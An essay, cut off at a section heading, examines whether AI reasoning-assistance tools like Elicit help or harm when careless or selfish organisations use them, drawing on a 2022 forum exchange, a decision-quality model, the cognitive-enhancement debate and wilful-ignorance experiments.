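# Would a Reasoning Tool Improve the Decisions of Careless or Selfish Users?

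## The question and the exchange that raised it

A reasoning-assistance tool is software that helps people or organisations find evidence, forecast, compare options and see consequences before deciding. Such tools became far more capable in the 2020s, when developers began building them on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Almost anyone can now use one, including people who give little thought to side effects and organisations that care little about whom their decisions hurt.

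People disagree about whether better reasoning would improve the decisions of careless or selfish users. Some expect that a careless user who can easily foresee harm will often avoid it. Others expect companies, armies and government departments to use the same help to get what they already want in ways that harm other people. Both arguments appeared within a few paragraphs of each other in an April 2022 comment thread between Andreas Stuhlmüller, who was building the reasoning-assistance tool Elicit, and a reader who admired Elicit but worried about who would end up using it.

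### Ought and Elicit

Stuhlmüller had researched cognitive science at Stanford, according to Foresight Institute's *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, and had co-founded Ought, a non-profit lab that had ten staff in 2022. Ought predicted on its home page that machine learning would transform every area of life with plenty of data and easily measured goals, and asked whether it would also make people wiser. Answers to many of the questions that call for wisdom can't be scored quickly. A chess program can learn from its wins and losses, but nobody can train a system that way to judge a pension reform whose results won't be known for forty years.

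Ought's approach to this was to supervise the steps of the reasoning and not just the result. In August 2022 Ought's staff gave the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a drug trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers running it knew who was getting the real drug. The software could split this into one question about the participants and another about the researchers. It could then split the first into whether there was a placebo and whether the participants knew if they were getting it. After these splits, a language model only has to judge whether one paragraph mentions a placebo, and a person can check that.

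Elicit began as an aid for forecasters. Ought (2020) described it as software that helped them put probabilities on outcomes, track how their beliefs changed and work on forecasts together. The staff came to think that the underlying research was limiting many forecasts, so they turned Elicit into a research assistant. By the spring of 2022 it could search for, summarise and classify academic papers on a user's question. It had about 1,500 monthly users in April and about 10,000 in August.

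Ought intended Elicit for researchers first and for other people later. In *Ought's theory of change*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible), Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) wrote that Ought would succeed if Elicit radically increased the amount of good reasoning in the world. For experts, that meant improving on the best existing reasoning. For everyone else, it meant helping people reason well when they lacked the tools, expertise, time or mental energy to do so on their own. Stuhlmüller and Byun also hoped to show that a system with supervised steps could grow large and stay safe.

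The founders' case for automating reasoning starts from the rarity of good reasoning. In an October 2023 statement of its mission, Elicit, by then a separate company, complained of governments that base their pandemic preparations on bias and political pressure, courts that use evidence selectively, and companies that choose strategies out of overconfidence. It argued that automation could make good reasoning "extremely cheap", and defined good reasoning as reasoning that reliably arrives at true beliefs and good decisions.

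That definition doesn't specify who a good decision has to benefit. Elicit at one point explains "good" as "beneficial". But the improvement it hopes for in companies is a more accurate view of customers, competitors and the market, which would help a company whether or not it helped anyone else.

### The exchange of April 2022

Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote in Ought's post that they wanted AI to help more with research, forecasting, planning and decision-making than with persuasion, keeping people engaged and military robotics. In response, a commenter asked whether their work might instead improve "the competence of actors who are less altruistic and less careful about unintended consequences", such as many companies, militaries and government institutions. The commenter also doubted that Ought could control this, since others could easily copy a public product, and suggested that Ought aim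 less at commercial success.

Stuhlmüller, who posts as stuhlmueller, answered separately for "less altruistic" and "less careful" actors. He wanted less careful people to use Elicit because he thought it would help them recognise more unintended consequences and find actions closer to their own values. He hoped that people would use good reasoning if it became easy enough. "In a sense, we're all less careful actors right now," he added. He made no such prediction about less altruistic actors. Ought favoured more altruistic actors when deciding whom to work with, give access to and improve Elicit for, and it monitored use to prevent misuse.

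A less careful actor overlooks side effects that would matter to it if it saw them. A less altruistic actor gives little or no weight to harm done to others, even when it sees the harm. Suppose a factory manager is about to switch to a cheaper solvent that will seep into the neighbours' wells. If he is careless, learning about the wells from a reasoning tool will probably stop him. If he does not care about the neighbours, he will treat the same information as a legal risk, and the tool can go on to help him manage it. An outside observer can't tell the careless manager from the selfish one until they learn about the wells. One organisation can also be careless about some harms and indifferent to others.

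Stuhlmüller's two answers also conflict, because addressing carelessness means spreading the tool as widely as possible, while addressing selfishness means keeping it from some people. He wrote in the same reply that the best outcome would be a widely adopted product that helps everyone think through consequences and act in line with their values. That would include selfish users, and the commenter was afraid of them acting more closely in line with their values.

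The commenter had also worried that Elicit would speed up research on more powerful AI more than research on AI safety. Stuhlmüller replied that a tool useful enough to help much with the first should also be very useful for the second. This reply has some merit, but it doesn't apply to the selfish factory manager. His neighbours gain nothing from his better planner unless they, or a regulator or journalist on their side, use one too.

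The commenter thanked him for spelling out what "careful" might mean and admitted to having been fuzzy about it, but remained uneasy. The commenter thought better planning might not make enough actors careful about the gravest risks, because important actors so rarely seem to care enough about them, even about pandemics, which people can foresee and prepare for fairly well.

A government that neglects pandemic planning after its own experts have warned it (a later section looks at Britain's) does not fit easily into either of Stuhlmüller's categories. It knows about the risk but puts other things first, and it is not plainly selfish, since its own citizens and ministers will fall ill too. If large organisations usually fail this way, a tool that supplies more foresight would give them something they already have. In his last comment in the thread, Stuhlmüller conceded that Ought was only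 reporting its current guess. He said it would monitor how people used Elicit, study the effects, and change its plans if the harms turned out to outweigh the benefits.

### Reasoning that serves any plan

The subject came up again on 9 August 2022, when Ought held an AMA ("ask me anything") on the same forum. A questioner pointed out that open-ended reasoning could be used for persuasion and military robotics as well as for anything else. Stuhlmüller answered that every tool has some use outside its main purpose, but that Elicit was unlikely to be as useful for persuasion or military robotics as tools designed for them.

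The questioner accepted the general point but denied that it applied here. A chess program is hard to use for other purposes, but "high-quality reasoning" sounded to the questioner like almost the most general kind of problem-solving anyone could aim for. Somebody could plan military robots with the tool and still be using it for its main purpose. This seems right, because Ought had said Elicit would eventually be a general-purpose assistant for any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions, and a plan to hurt people involves all four.

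Stuhlmüller agreed that misuse was a concern and said that Ought could monitor and restrict use as needed. He thought the problem was fairly tractable because it resembles problems people already deal with, and he suggested that Elicit's own tools could help judge whether a given use was misuse. He also noted that "misuse" is relative to some set of values, and that Ought might eventually have to invest a lot in the problem. The questioner then asked whether Ought would reconsider the whole product if monitoring and restricting its use were impossible. No one in the thread replied to that question.

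Another participant asked about confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, and Ought's staff again separated two groups. Some people end up with one-sided evidence by accident, because good reasoning is slow and difficult. For them, Elicit had a feature that looked for papers with different conclusions and displayed them next to the paper the user had opened. Other people seek out one-sided evidence on purpose. The staff admitted that Elicit might, for the moment, help these people slightly more than other tools did. In the longer run, they expected it to be no more useful to them than other search tools with language models. They also expected better tools to make it easier for everyone else to expose misleading arguments. This last point adds to the optimistic case because it doesn't require selfish users to improve, only that someone else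 is checking their arguments and has the evidence to expose them.

### Elicit and the general assistants in 2026

In April 2022 Stuhlmüller said that a non-profit had no obligation to make a commercially successful product. Seventeen months later Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a new public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit. Ought kept a stake in the company and expected to do very little for the next few years. Elicit started with $9 million and more than 200,000 monthly users, some of them at the drug companies Genentech and Novartis.

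Elicit has since moved from finding evidence towards helping people decide. When it raised another $22 million in February 2025, it said it would expand beyond academic research to organisations across industries, and mentioned a consulting firm that already used Elicit to advise government and private clients. Its product in 2026 is a research agent, software that plans and carries out searches and analyses by itself. Elicit says more than 5 million researchers trust it, advertises the agent as "built for high-stakes decisions", and markets its products to drug companies, makers of consumer goods, and people in policy and government. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) explains that the agent can also monitor a user's competitors daily or weekly.

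Elicit now seeks customers among companies and governments, two of the three groups that worried the commenter. This doesn't prove harm, since a drug company that reads the evidence properly may well save lives. But Elicit is now very different from a small lab that chooses altruistic researchers to work with.

The question also no longer depends on Elicit, because a user it turned away could use a general assistant instead. Times Higher Education lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity, Mistral and Copilot as general assistants that can analyse and synthesise data, and reports that Elicit relies on versions of ChatGPT and Claude for parts of its work.

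### The claims to test

Stuhlmüller's two answers contain five separate claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. The tool improves its users' reasoning. What counts here is decision quality, meaning how well an actor's choices serve its own aims. In 2022 Ought had users' reports that Elicit saved them an hour or two a week, and expected to run a more formal trial at some point. Elicit has since reported that its search finds 95% of the relevant studies, in a test across 994 Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical evidence). The AI Search Evidence Wiki, an independent collection of findings, is less flattering: Elicit missed more studies than completed reviews had, and a person still needs to check the data it extracts. Either way, a good reading list is not yet a good decision.

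2. Careless people will use it. Cheapness helps only if cost was what stopped them. Ought chose researchers as its first users partly because they already cared about reasoning well, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about anybody else. In Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, the text of a talk from October 2025, Stuhlmüller said that getting people to adopt such tools might be the most important work of all.

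3. They will then see the side effects. This depends on what they ask. In the same talk Stuhlmüller showed an unfinished version of Elicit the question of what would happen if California tried to secede, and it asked him which aspects of the outcome he cared about, such as legal precedents or timelines. A factory manager who doesn't think to mention the neighbours may get a thorough comparison of solvents with no column for wells.

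4. Seeing the side effects will change what they do. For a less careful actor this is true by definition, at least as far as its wishes go. What nobody can settle by definition is how many of the companies, armies and governments that look careless really are, and how many have seen the harm and carried on.

5. The maker can keep bad users out. Ought proposed to do it by choosing its users and monitoring them. A later section examines how such controls have worked.

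The hope for careless users depends on claims 1 to 4 all being true, and organisations can drop out along the way. Suppose the tool works, seven in ten careless-looking organisations adopt it, seven in ten of those notice the harm, and seven in ten of those act on it. Then only about a third of them (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34) change course. The fear about selfish users depends only on claim 1 being true and claim 5 being false.

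## When better reasoning helps other people and when it harms them

Counting how many organisations change course leaves out how much each one matters. One large company that carries out a harmful plan more competently could outweigh a hundred careless offices that each correct a small mistake. In 2021 Lizka Vaintrob, an intern at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, proposed a simple model that accounts for this. She had been finishing a project on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and wanted a way to judge how much good it did to support them. The question confused her, and she ended up writing about efforts to improve institutions' decisions in general.

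### Vaintrob's model

Vaintrob rated institutions on two scales. One is decision quality, which takes an institution's aims as given. The other is value alignment, meaning how far those aims coincide with the welfare of everyone affected. She suggested that, very roughly,

benefit = value alignment × decision quality × other factors

where the other factors include the institution's power. Alignment can be negative, and then better decisions do more harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a charity has an alignment of 0.5 and a polluter −0.5, and that a new tool raises the decision quality of both from 2 to 3. The charity's benefit goes from 1 to 1.5, and the polluter's harm grows by exactly as much.

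An institution can score well on alignment without good intentions. Vaintrob counted a finance company that wants only profit as aligned if its business happens to leave people better off. Her example of bad alignment was an institution that wants only to open giant factory farms.

In these terms, a less careful actor has fairly good aims but makes poor decisions, so a reasoning-assistance tool should make it more useful to everyone. A less altruistic actor has aims that do other people little good or hurt them, and the same tool makes it better at pursuing those aims. The Effective Institutions Project, a group whose framework Vaintrob built on, had already warned that treating an institution's goals as given may produce decisions that are good for the institution and harmful by any wider standard. But when the group asked for comments on a definition that included bringing institutions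 closer to the aims of effective altruism, most of the 43 people who replied disliked that part, and several wanted such projects to follow the institutions' own preferences.

Ian David Moss, who co-wrote some of the work Vaintrob drew on, replied, among other criticisms, that decision quality mattered less than resources, at least in the short run. Denmark's government may on average make better decisions than the American one, but it would be hard to argue that Denmark's decisions matter more. Vaintrob agreed that power was at least as important and said she would draw it as a third dimension.

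Moss also raised the case of a typical private health insurer in the United States. Its stated goal is the health of millions of patients, but in practice it does predatory things to grow and to enrich its main stakeholders. Moss asked whether its decisions or its aims would have improved if it began to pursue its stated goal. Vaintrob answered that its aims would have, because she meant the values an institution acts on. Somebody at the insurer who consults a reasoning tool will probably ask how to reduce the cost of claims, not how to live up to the mission statement, so the tool will improve decisions about reducing that cost.

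### Why a tool for everyone might still do good

Vaintrob called a tool value-neutral if it isn't meant to change anyone's aims and its makers don't reserve it for institutions with good aims. Elicit is more value-neutral now than when Ought favoured altruistic users.

Under Vaintrob's formula, a value-neutral tool that improves every institution's decisions by the same proportion magnifies their combined effect, whether that effect is good or bad. Anyone defending value-neutral tools therefore has to show that the combined effect is good, that the tool will change people's aims, or that it will help good institutions more than bad ones. Vaintrob considered four defences of roughly this kind and ended up sceptical, though open to better arguments.

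It is plausible that most institutions already have benign aims, since people set them up to benefit somebody and rarely to hurt anybody. Many private firms also add to economic growth, which tends to make people better off. But most institutions could be benign and their combined effect still harmful. Suppose nine institutions each do 1 unit of good and a tenth does 12 units of harm, for a total of −3. A tool that makes all ten a third more effective brings the total to −4. Vaintrob thought the farming industry, or some research that makes dangerous viruses more infectious, might do enough harm to outweigh the good in this way. She had seen no analysis that ruled this out and couldn't produce one herself.

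Better decisions might also lead to better aims. Vaintrob took an example from Marie Buhl and Tom Barnes's assessment of ways to improve democracy. They scored making elected representatives reflect voters' preferences more accurately at 8 out of 10, largely because it seemed to lower the risk of authoritarian rule and of war between great powers. If so, a purely technical change to the voting system would serve good ends even if nobody intended it to. But Vaintrob could find no general argument that this happens. She pointed to the orthogonality thesis, the idea in AI research that a system can become more intelligent without moving toward any particular goals. A voting system that reflects voters' preferences more accurately will also do so when those preferences are harmful.

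Stuhlmüller's hope for careless users doesn't depend on this defence, because they already want good outcomes for the people they hurt by accident. The defence is needed for selfish users, but it is weakest in their case.

Better reasoning may also benefit society as a whole in vaguer ways. If technology companies regularly published what had gone wrong with their decisions, for example, other people would learn from it and might come to expect the same honesty from everyone. Vaintrob found this kind of benefit plausible but too hard to trace to be a main reason for building anything. Better reasoning also affects which institutions survive. She thought these effects could be enormous, but that nobody could reliably predict whether they would be good or bad. Moss gave a reason to be slightly more pessimistic, pointing out that an institution with few scruples can choose from more options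 than a scrupulous rival, which may help it win.

Vaintrob questioned the last defence, that good institutions will adopt the tools first. She thought it safest to assume that adoption is unrelated to how good an institution's aims are, because she knew of efficient, technologically advanced institutions that seemed to her extremely harmful, and of kind ones that were slow to change.

Moss disagreed here. He wrote that professional life is very siloed, and that tools anyone could use in theory may in practice spread through networks of well-intentioned people. He believed something like this was happening with Metaculus, a website where people make and compare forecasts. Vaintrob called his argument a really good point.

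Moss gave no figures, but his account is believable for a specialised tool that spreads by word of mouth. Ought's choice of researchers as its first users worked in much the same way. His account is less believable once a company has salespeople, because then an organisation needs only money to find out about the tool, and harmful organisations have as much money as others. The advantage he describes may well be real for a few years early on and disappear when the tool succeeds.

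Vaintrob concluded that people who want to improve decisions should either choose whom they help or build tools that are easier to use for the common good than against it. A single measure of decision quality is not detailed enough to show whether a reasoning tool meets that standard, so we have to look more closely at how the tool affects a decision.

### Foresight and new options

The Effective Institutions Project divided decision quality into four elements: whether an institution acts on its stated goals, whether it gives important decisions enough attention, how accurate its predictions are, and how wide a range of options it considers. Reasoning-assistance tools are supposed to help with the last two, but better predictions and more options can have opposite effects on people outside the institution.

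The numbers in this example are invented. The factory manager from the previous section scores each option by adding his own gain to *w* times its effect on other people. If *w* is 0, he doesn't care about his neighbours at all, and if it is 1, he cares about their losses as much as his own. He knows of two options. Solvent A gains him 10 and does 20 of damage to the neighbours' wells, while solvent B gains him 8 and does 2 of damage. He hasn't noticed the damage from either, so he compares 10 with 8 and picks A.

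Once a tool shows the manager the damage, A scores 10 − 20*w* and B scores 8 − 2*w*. B scores higher if 18*w* is more than 2, which means *w* is above about 0.11. He only has to count a neighbour's loss at a little over a tenth of his own to choose B.

Suppose the tool also finds a third option that hadn't occurred to him. Solvent C gains him 14 and does 40 of damage, so it scores 14 − 40*w*. He now picks B only if 38*w* is more than 6, or *w* is above about 0.16. Below that he picks C.

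| Option | Manager's gain | Effect on others | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| B | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| C | 14 | −40 | −26 |

Without the tool, the total is −10 whatever the manager's values are. With it, a manager with a *w* of 0.3 moves to B, which raises the total to 6, while one with a *w* of 0.05 moves to C, which lowers it to −26. A manager with a *w* of 0.13 would have switched to B if the tool had shown him only the damage. Because it also found C, he chooses C and knowingly does more harm than he did without the tool.

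With these numbers, the improvement and the deterioration are both 16. If all managers had equal power, the tool would do good overall as long as more than half had a *w* above 0.16. But Moss's point about power matters a good deal here, because if the managers below that line ran factories three times as large, more than three quarters of managers would have to be above it.

Suppose the manager in the illustration is careless and never mentions the neighbours, and the tool reports only that C would gain him 14. He picks C even if his *w* is 1. A tool that is better at finding profitable options than at pointing out who gets hurt can thus make a well-meaning user more harmful. Stuhlmüller's case for giving the tool to careless people works only if the tool shows side effects they haven't asked about, or at least does so about as reliably as it finds new options.

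New options aren't always bad for other people. If the tool had found a solvent that gained the manager 12 and did no damage, he would have preferred it to both A and B even with a *w* of 0, and the total would have been 12. Inventions like this are a large part of why people expect knowledge to make the world better. Industries will differ in how often a search for profit turns up options like this one and how often it turns up options like C, and both depend a lot on the law.

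### The argument over cognitive enhancement

Unlike a manager with a low *w*, a few people want to hurt others. Their *w* is negative, so learning that an option would do harm makes it more attractive to them. Philosophers have argued about these people since 2008, when Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu published a paper on cognitive enhancement (improving memory and learning with drugs or genetic changes). They thought cognitive enhancement could be dangerous without moral enhancement, which would make people more altruistic and just, by biological means if education wasn't enough.

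Persson and Savulescu first argued that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good. In 2007 a gunman at Virginia Tech, an American university, killed 32 people within minutes, and hardly anyone saves 32 lives that fast. Scientific progress enables smaller and smaller groups to kill millions, for instance with engineered viruses, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to do this, but among billions there are bound to be some, and nobody will soon be able to enhance human morality enough to prevent it. They concluded that scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and that cognitive enhancement makes it worse still until effective moral enhancement is available.

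The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, raised several objections to this argument and called its opening claim "totally implausible". In December 2009, a passenger named Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, probably saving about nine times as many people as the gunman had killed. Smallpox vaccination saved far more people.

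Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answered that Schuringa could save those people only because somebody else was about to kill them. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but few will ever get the chance to rescue one. They compared a life to a house of cards: removing any one card brings it down, but keeping it up means looking after nearly all of them. Their argument seems stronger than Harris's. He showed that people sometimes do a great deal of good quickly, but nobody had denied that, and most of his examples depend on an existing threat.

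Harris was more convincing about carelessness. The astronomer Martin Rees had warned that an incompetent person could cause a disaster on the scale that people fear from terrorists. Harris argued that accidents and negligence were at least as likely as wickedness to cause a catastrophe, and that moral enhancement would do nothing about them, whereas cognitive enhancement might. Persson and Savulescu agreed that incompetence could be as much of a problem as malice, but said they had concentrated on malice because they were making a case for moral enhancement.

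Harris's village idiot is a less careful actor, and Persson and Savulescu's wicked minority is worse than just less altruistic. Their disagreement therefore resembles the one between Stuhlmüller and his commenter, except that it is about pills instead of software. Nobody in either debate has counted how much harm each group causes.

Harris also thought cognitive enhancement was a kind of moral enhancement, since racism, for example, usually rests on false beliefs that education can correct. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon went further in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), objecting to treating the two as separate aims. If they're right, Vaintrob's second defence is stronger than she supposed. Persson and Savulescu accepted that knowledge can reduce racism but denied that it is enough, because a good person must also want to do right more strongly than he wants to favour himself or his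 own group. Harris had himself admitted how bad people are at doing what they know they should, which supports their point.

In the solvent illustration, the manager normally learns about the damage while *w* stays the same. Learning more could also raise *w* if he had cared little about his neighbours because of a false belief, such as that they had all agreed to sell up and leave. That must happen sometimes. But if he cares little about them because they can't afford a lawyer, he has made no factual mistake for the tool to correct.

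Harris's remaining objection was that people die every day of things that faster science might have prevented, and he accused Persson and Savulescu of wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They denied this, replying that they had said only that progress was worse in one respect. They wanted to pursue cognitive and moral enhancement together, since moral enhancement would itself have to come from science. In a later paper they went a little further, speculating that technological development had become bad on balance about half a century earlier, when weapons became able to end all worthwhile life, and would remain so until people could handle those weapons responsibly.

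Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 2% chance of a small gain and a 1% chance of losing everything, and said it would be almost crazy to enter. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Elizabeth Fenton (2010) replied that the gain looks small only to people who already live well. It could be very large for people whose crops fail or who have a disease that nobody can yet treat. She also thought that doing without enhancement was risky, because climate change might become irreversible unless cleverer scientists, or cleverer economists and politicians, found a solution in time.

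She also borrowed a point from the philosopher Allen Buchanan. Persson and Savulescu had suggested that one person's cognitive enhancement tends to be bad for everyone else. Buchanan argued that some enhancements have network effects, so each person gains more from them when other people have them too. Literacy is an older example, since being the only person who can write is of little use. Buchanan's argument supports the view that society gains broadly from better reasoning, but it leaves open how the gains are divided when two people with the same tool want opposite things.

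Persson and Savulescu replied to Fenton that even a slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. The argument about reasoning tools depends heavily on how far one accepts this. If the worst a user can do is poison some wells, it makes sense to judge the tool by whether it does more good than harm across all its users, and a selfish minority doesn't settle the matter. If a single user could start a pandemic with its help, the average hardly matters, because no number of better decisions elsewhere would make up for that one. The companies and government departments that worried Stuhlmüller's commenter mostly pose the more limited kind of risk, but some military uses could be catastrophic.

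### Forethought's position in 2026

Forethought, an organisation that studies how the world might get safely through the arrival of advanced AI, has worked out the optimistic view in more detail and with more doubts than most. Its *Design Sketches* (2026) describes "angels-on-the-shoulder", software that would help people make decisions they still endorse later. One version would watch a user's email and documents for signs that he was about to do something risky, unkind or contrary to his stated values. It would then show him a short summary of the risk, ask a few questions and offer alternatives, such as waiting a day or getting a colleague to look.

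In a rough research note, Forethought is "inclined to the view" that things go better overall when people make better decisions by their own standards, though it admits that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world. Its main reason is that many serious mistakes, private and public, look obvious in retrospect, such as when a government adopts a policy without understanding how people will respond to the new incentives. This is a good reason if most major harm comes from blunders, but it hardly applies to harm that suits the person who causes it.

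The same note describes a "deep briefing" tool that would do in minutes what a team of analysts does in days. For any decision, it would list everyone affected, why they care and how much power they have. A selfish factory manager could see from that list that his neighbours have no power, and stop worrying about them. A designer would probably struggle to withhold the list from him and still give it to a careless manager, since both would ask for it in the same words.

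Adoption is a difficulty even where better reasoning would help other people. Forethought expects that some of the people who would gain most from software that helps them reflect will be among the least likely to use it, because their fixed beliefs make it hard to start. For example, a manager who has never wondered whether he is careless won't look for a tool to make him more careful. Forethought is especially concerned about important decision-makers in governments and AI companies, whose blind spots affect everyone else.

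Forethought is more worried in its *Design sketches* (2026) of tools for "strategic awareness", published less than two weeks later. The tools would automate forecasting, exploring possible futures, and analysing public information to work out what powerful people and organisations are really doing. Forethought calls them "double-edged swords" that might empower unsavoury actors at least as much as society at large. Its best guess is that developing them would still do good overall, especially if many people have them, but it describes this as a judgement call worth revisiting.

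It describes two kinds of misuse. The tools might make it easier for people to scheme, meaning to devise plans that benefit them at the expense of the rest of the world. They might also make the rich richer. If forecasts keep improving as more computing power is used, those who can afford the best ones may use them to outmanoeuvre everybody else. Forethought expects the main users to be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools may take a lot of time and computing power to use well. The commenter gave Stuhlmüller nearly the same list in 2022. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that, once AI systems do much of the development work, whoever is willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong tools of this kind quickly. Moss's networks of well-intentioned people would have little influence over someone who can build their own tools.

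The order in which these tools improve may matter too. Forethought sees a clearer way to improve forecasting than scenario planning, because software learns little from results that arrive slowly, a problem Ought also faced. Software will probably get good at predicting next quarter's sales sooner than at predicting what a solvent does to groundwater over fifteen years, though Forethought doesn't draw this conclusion. The user would then have a better idea of his own gain than of the harm to others, which is how even a kind manager ends up with C in the solvent illustration.

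However, Forethought hopes that easier analysis of public information would make self-serving behaviour transparent. In the illustration, suppose the neighbours or a journalist can trace the damage to the factory, and the manager loses 0.2 in fines and lost business for every unit of harm he does. With a *w* of 0, he now gets 6 from A, 7.6 from B and 6 from C, so he picks B, and the penalty affects his choice just as caring about the harm would. The tool would then do good when used by people who watch him, even though it did only harm when he used it himself.

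This works only if outsiders can find out about the harm. Forethought points out that much of the relevant information is private, often most so where outside analysis would be most valuable, and that automated analysis will give people a further reason to be selective about what they reveal. A manager with a good planner can also use it to hide the damage. Forethought still thinks the effect would be good on balance, because outsiders could learn so much more from public information, but says it isn't confident.

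Forethought discussed the wider effect on society in a 2026 essay about AI and "epistemics", meaning how people work out what is true and what to do. Vaintrob, whose model had left the broad benefits of better reasoning as plausible but unexamined, helped run a workshop that shaped some of the essay's ideas. Forethought lists tools like the ones above among the benefits. It weighs these against unintended harms, such as a flood of plausible but wrong text and people losing the habit of thinking for themselves, and deliberate abuse, such as propaganda and surveillance. It thinks things "could go either way", and that the early direction matters a great deal because both good and bad reasoning tend to reinforce themselves. People with good tools are better able to recognise which new tools are good than people with bad ones.

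A company with no bad intentions might also train an AI system to increase its profits without recognising that this biases what the system tells people. And some limits on deliberate abuse may weaken. In the past, anyone who wanted to keep the public confused needed many helpers, and fewer people were willing to help as the distortions grew. Forethought expects AI to replace much of that labour, so a company that once had to persuade its own staff to mislead people could use software instead.

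The essay leaves open whether everybody has to reason better for the world to go well, or mainly the clearest thinkers. It also says a powerful few might keep very good tools for themselves and deliberately keep everyone else misinformed. Forethought doesn't know whether this is more likely than a general decline that affects the powerful too. Selfish users would do best if they had the tools and everyone else was misinformed, because they would see their options clearly and the people they harmed would struggle to find out who had done it.

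## Experiments on people who can harm others for money

The factory manager in the solvent example always looked at what the tool showed him and gave his neighbours' losses a fixed weight *w*, but real people may do neither. Since the 2000s, economists and psychologists have studied this by letting volunteers earn a little extra money at someone else's expense. More recent experiments add AI systems that advise the volunteers, act for them or approve of what they have done. The results bear on two of Stuhlmüller's claims: that careless people will use a tool once it is cheap, and that seeing the harm will change what they do.

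### Turning down free information

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced the game that most later studies use. A player chooses between option A, which pays him $6, and option B, which pays him $5. His choice also determines what an anonymous partner gets. In the simplest version, the player knows that the partner will get $1 under A and $5 under B, so he can give up $1 to get the partner $4 more. About three quarters of players chose B.

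In another version, players know only their own payoffs. One of two tables applies, with equal probability:

| | If interests conflict (player / partner) | If interests agree (player / partner) |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

A player can click a button, for free, to find out which table applies. Someone who wants to be fair has good reason to click, because he can then choose B if interests conflict and A, which is better for both, if they agree. But 44% of players chose without clicking, according to *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of such experiments. *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023), the published plan for a later experiment, adds that when interests did conflict, all the players who hadn't clicked took the $6.

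Wilful ignorance means choosing not to learn how one's choice affects others when finding out is easy. It doesn't fit Stuhlmüller's division into careless and selfish users. A player who knows the payoffs prefers B if his *w* is above 0.25, and about three quarters of players acted that way. The other quarter would take A whichever table applied, so they had no use for the button. If only they had ignored it, about 25% of players would have stayed ignorant, but about 19% more did. These extra players seem to be people who would have treated the partner fairly if they had known the payoffs, but preferred not to know. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many players are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. A player who doesn't click can take the extra dollar without having to think of himself as unfair.

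The finding has held up fairly well. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind version of the game that also controlled for other explanations. In *Ignorance by choice*, the first meta-analysis on the subject, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about what their choices did to others, and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result. If we assume that everyone who avoids the information then acts selfishly, and that everyone else acts as they would have anyway, about 16 of every 40 avoiders would have been generous had they known, and the other 24 would have been selfish regardless. This rough calculation gives nearly the same proportions as the original game.

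Two people in five didn't click the button, even though clicking takes almost no effort. This counts against Stuhlmüller's hope that people would use good reasoning if it became easy enough. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when it is cheaper, so a tool that makes foresight easier to get should reach some people who used to go without it, but it won't reach those who avoid foresight because of what they might learn.

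This is discouraging for the optimistic view, but the 40% depends heavily on the setting. Across the 14 studies for which Grossman and Hua could get the figures, the share of players who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. Some of those players were simply inattentive. In one Norwegian experiment with a charity as the recipient, 78% of players asked for the information, and ignorance made no significant difference to how selfishly they chose. The first attempt at the experiment in *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision*, with 116 pairs of players, produced no significant effect. In the pilot studies for that paper, small changes to the wording or the screen moved the share of ignorant players from almost zero to more than half.

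Defaults also affect how many players stay ignorant of the payoffs. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, far fewer did so when they had to choose whether to look than when not looking was the default, and fewer still when the game showed them the payoffs unless they declined. A chat assistant that answers only what the user asks leaves the user ignorant about other people by default. Its maker could change that by having it list the people a plan affects unless the user turns the list off.

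### Telling people what they didn't ask

A tool might also volunteer the information. In *Unwillingly Informed*, Grossman, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this by adding a third person who could reveal the payoffs to a player who had avoided them. Almost half the players tried to stay ignorant. When the third person told them anyway, they often changed their choice to benefit their partner, even at their own expense.

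This is good evidence for Stuhlmüller's view of careless users. It shows that many people who act selfishly will stop once somebody shows them the harm clearly, including people who had tried not to see it.

But they may not reward whoever informs them. Grossman and colleagues let players give the informer a bonus, and most did, but those who had received bad news were more likely to withhold it. *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* summarises an experiment by Soraperra and colleagues in which advisers competed for clients. About a quarter of the decision-makers wanted to avoid the information and looked for advisers who would suppress it. Because they could find such advisers, competition did little to reduce ignorance or make people more generous.

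A company that sells a reasoning tool faces a similar market. If its product repeatedly reminds customers of harm to neighbours, some will switch to one that doesn't, probably including many whose decisions most needed the reminder. Vu, who led the meta-analysis, has suggested that a plainer presentation might provoke less avoidance, because moralising threatens people's picture of themselves and so encourages them to look away. She says that researchers still need to test the idea more systematically. A line in a cost table that reads "contamination of 14 wells, likely within five years" might therefore influence a manager more than a paragraph about the manager's duties.

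### Advice to cheat and advice to be honest

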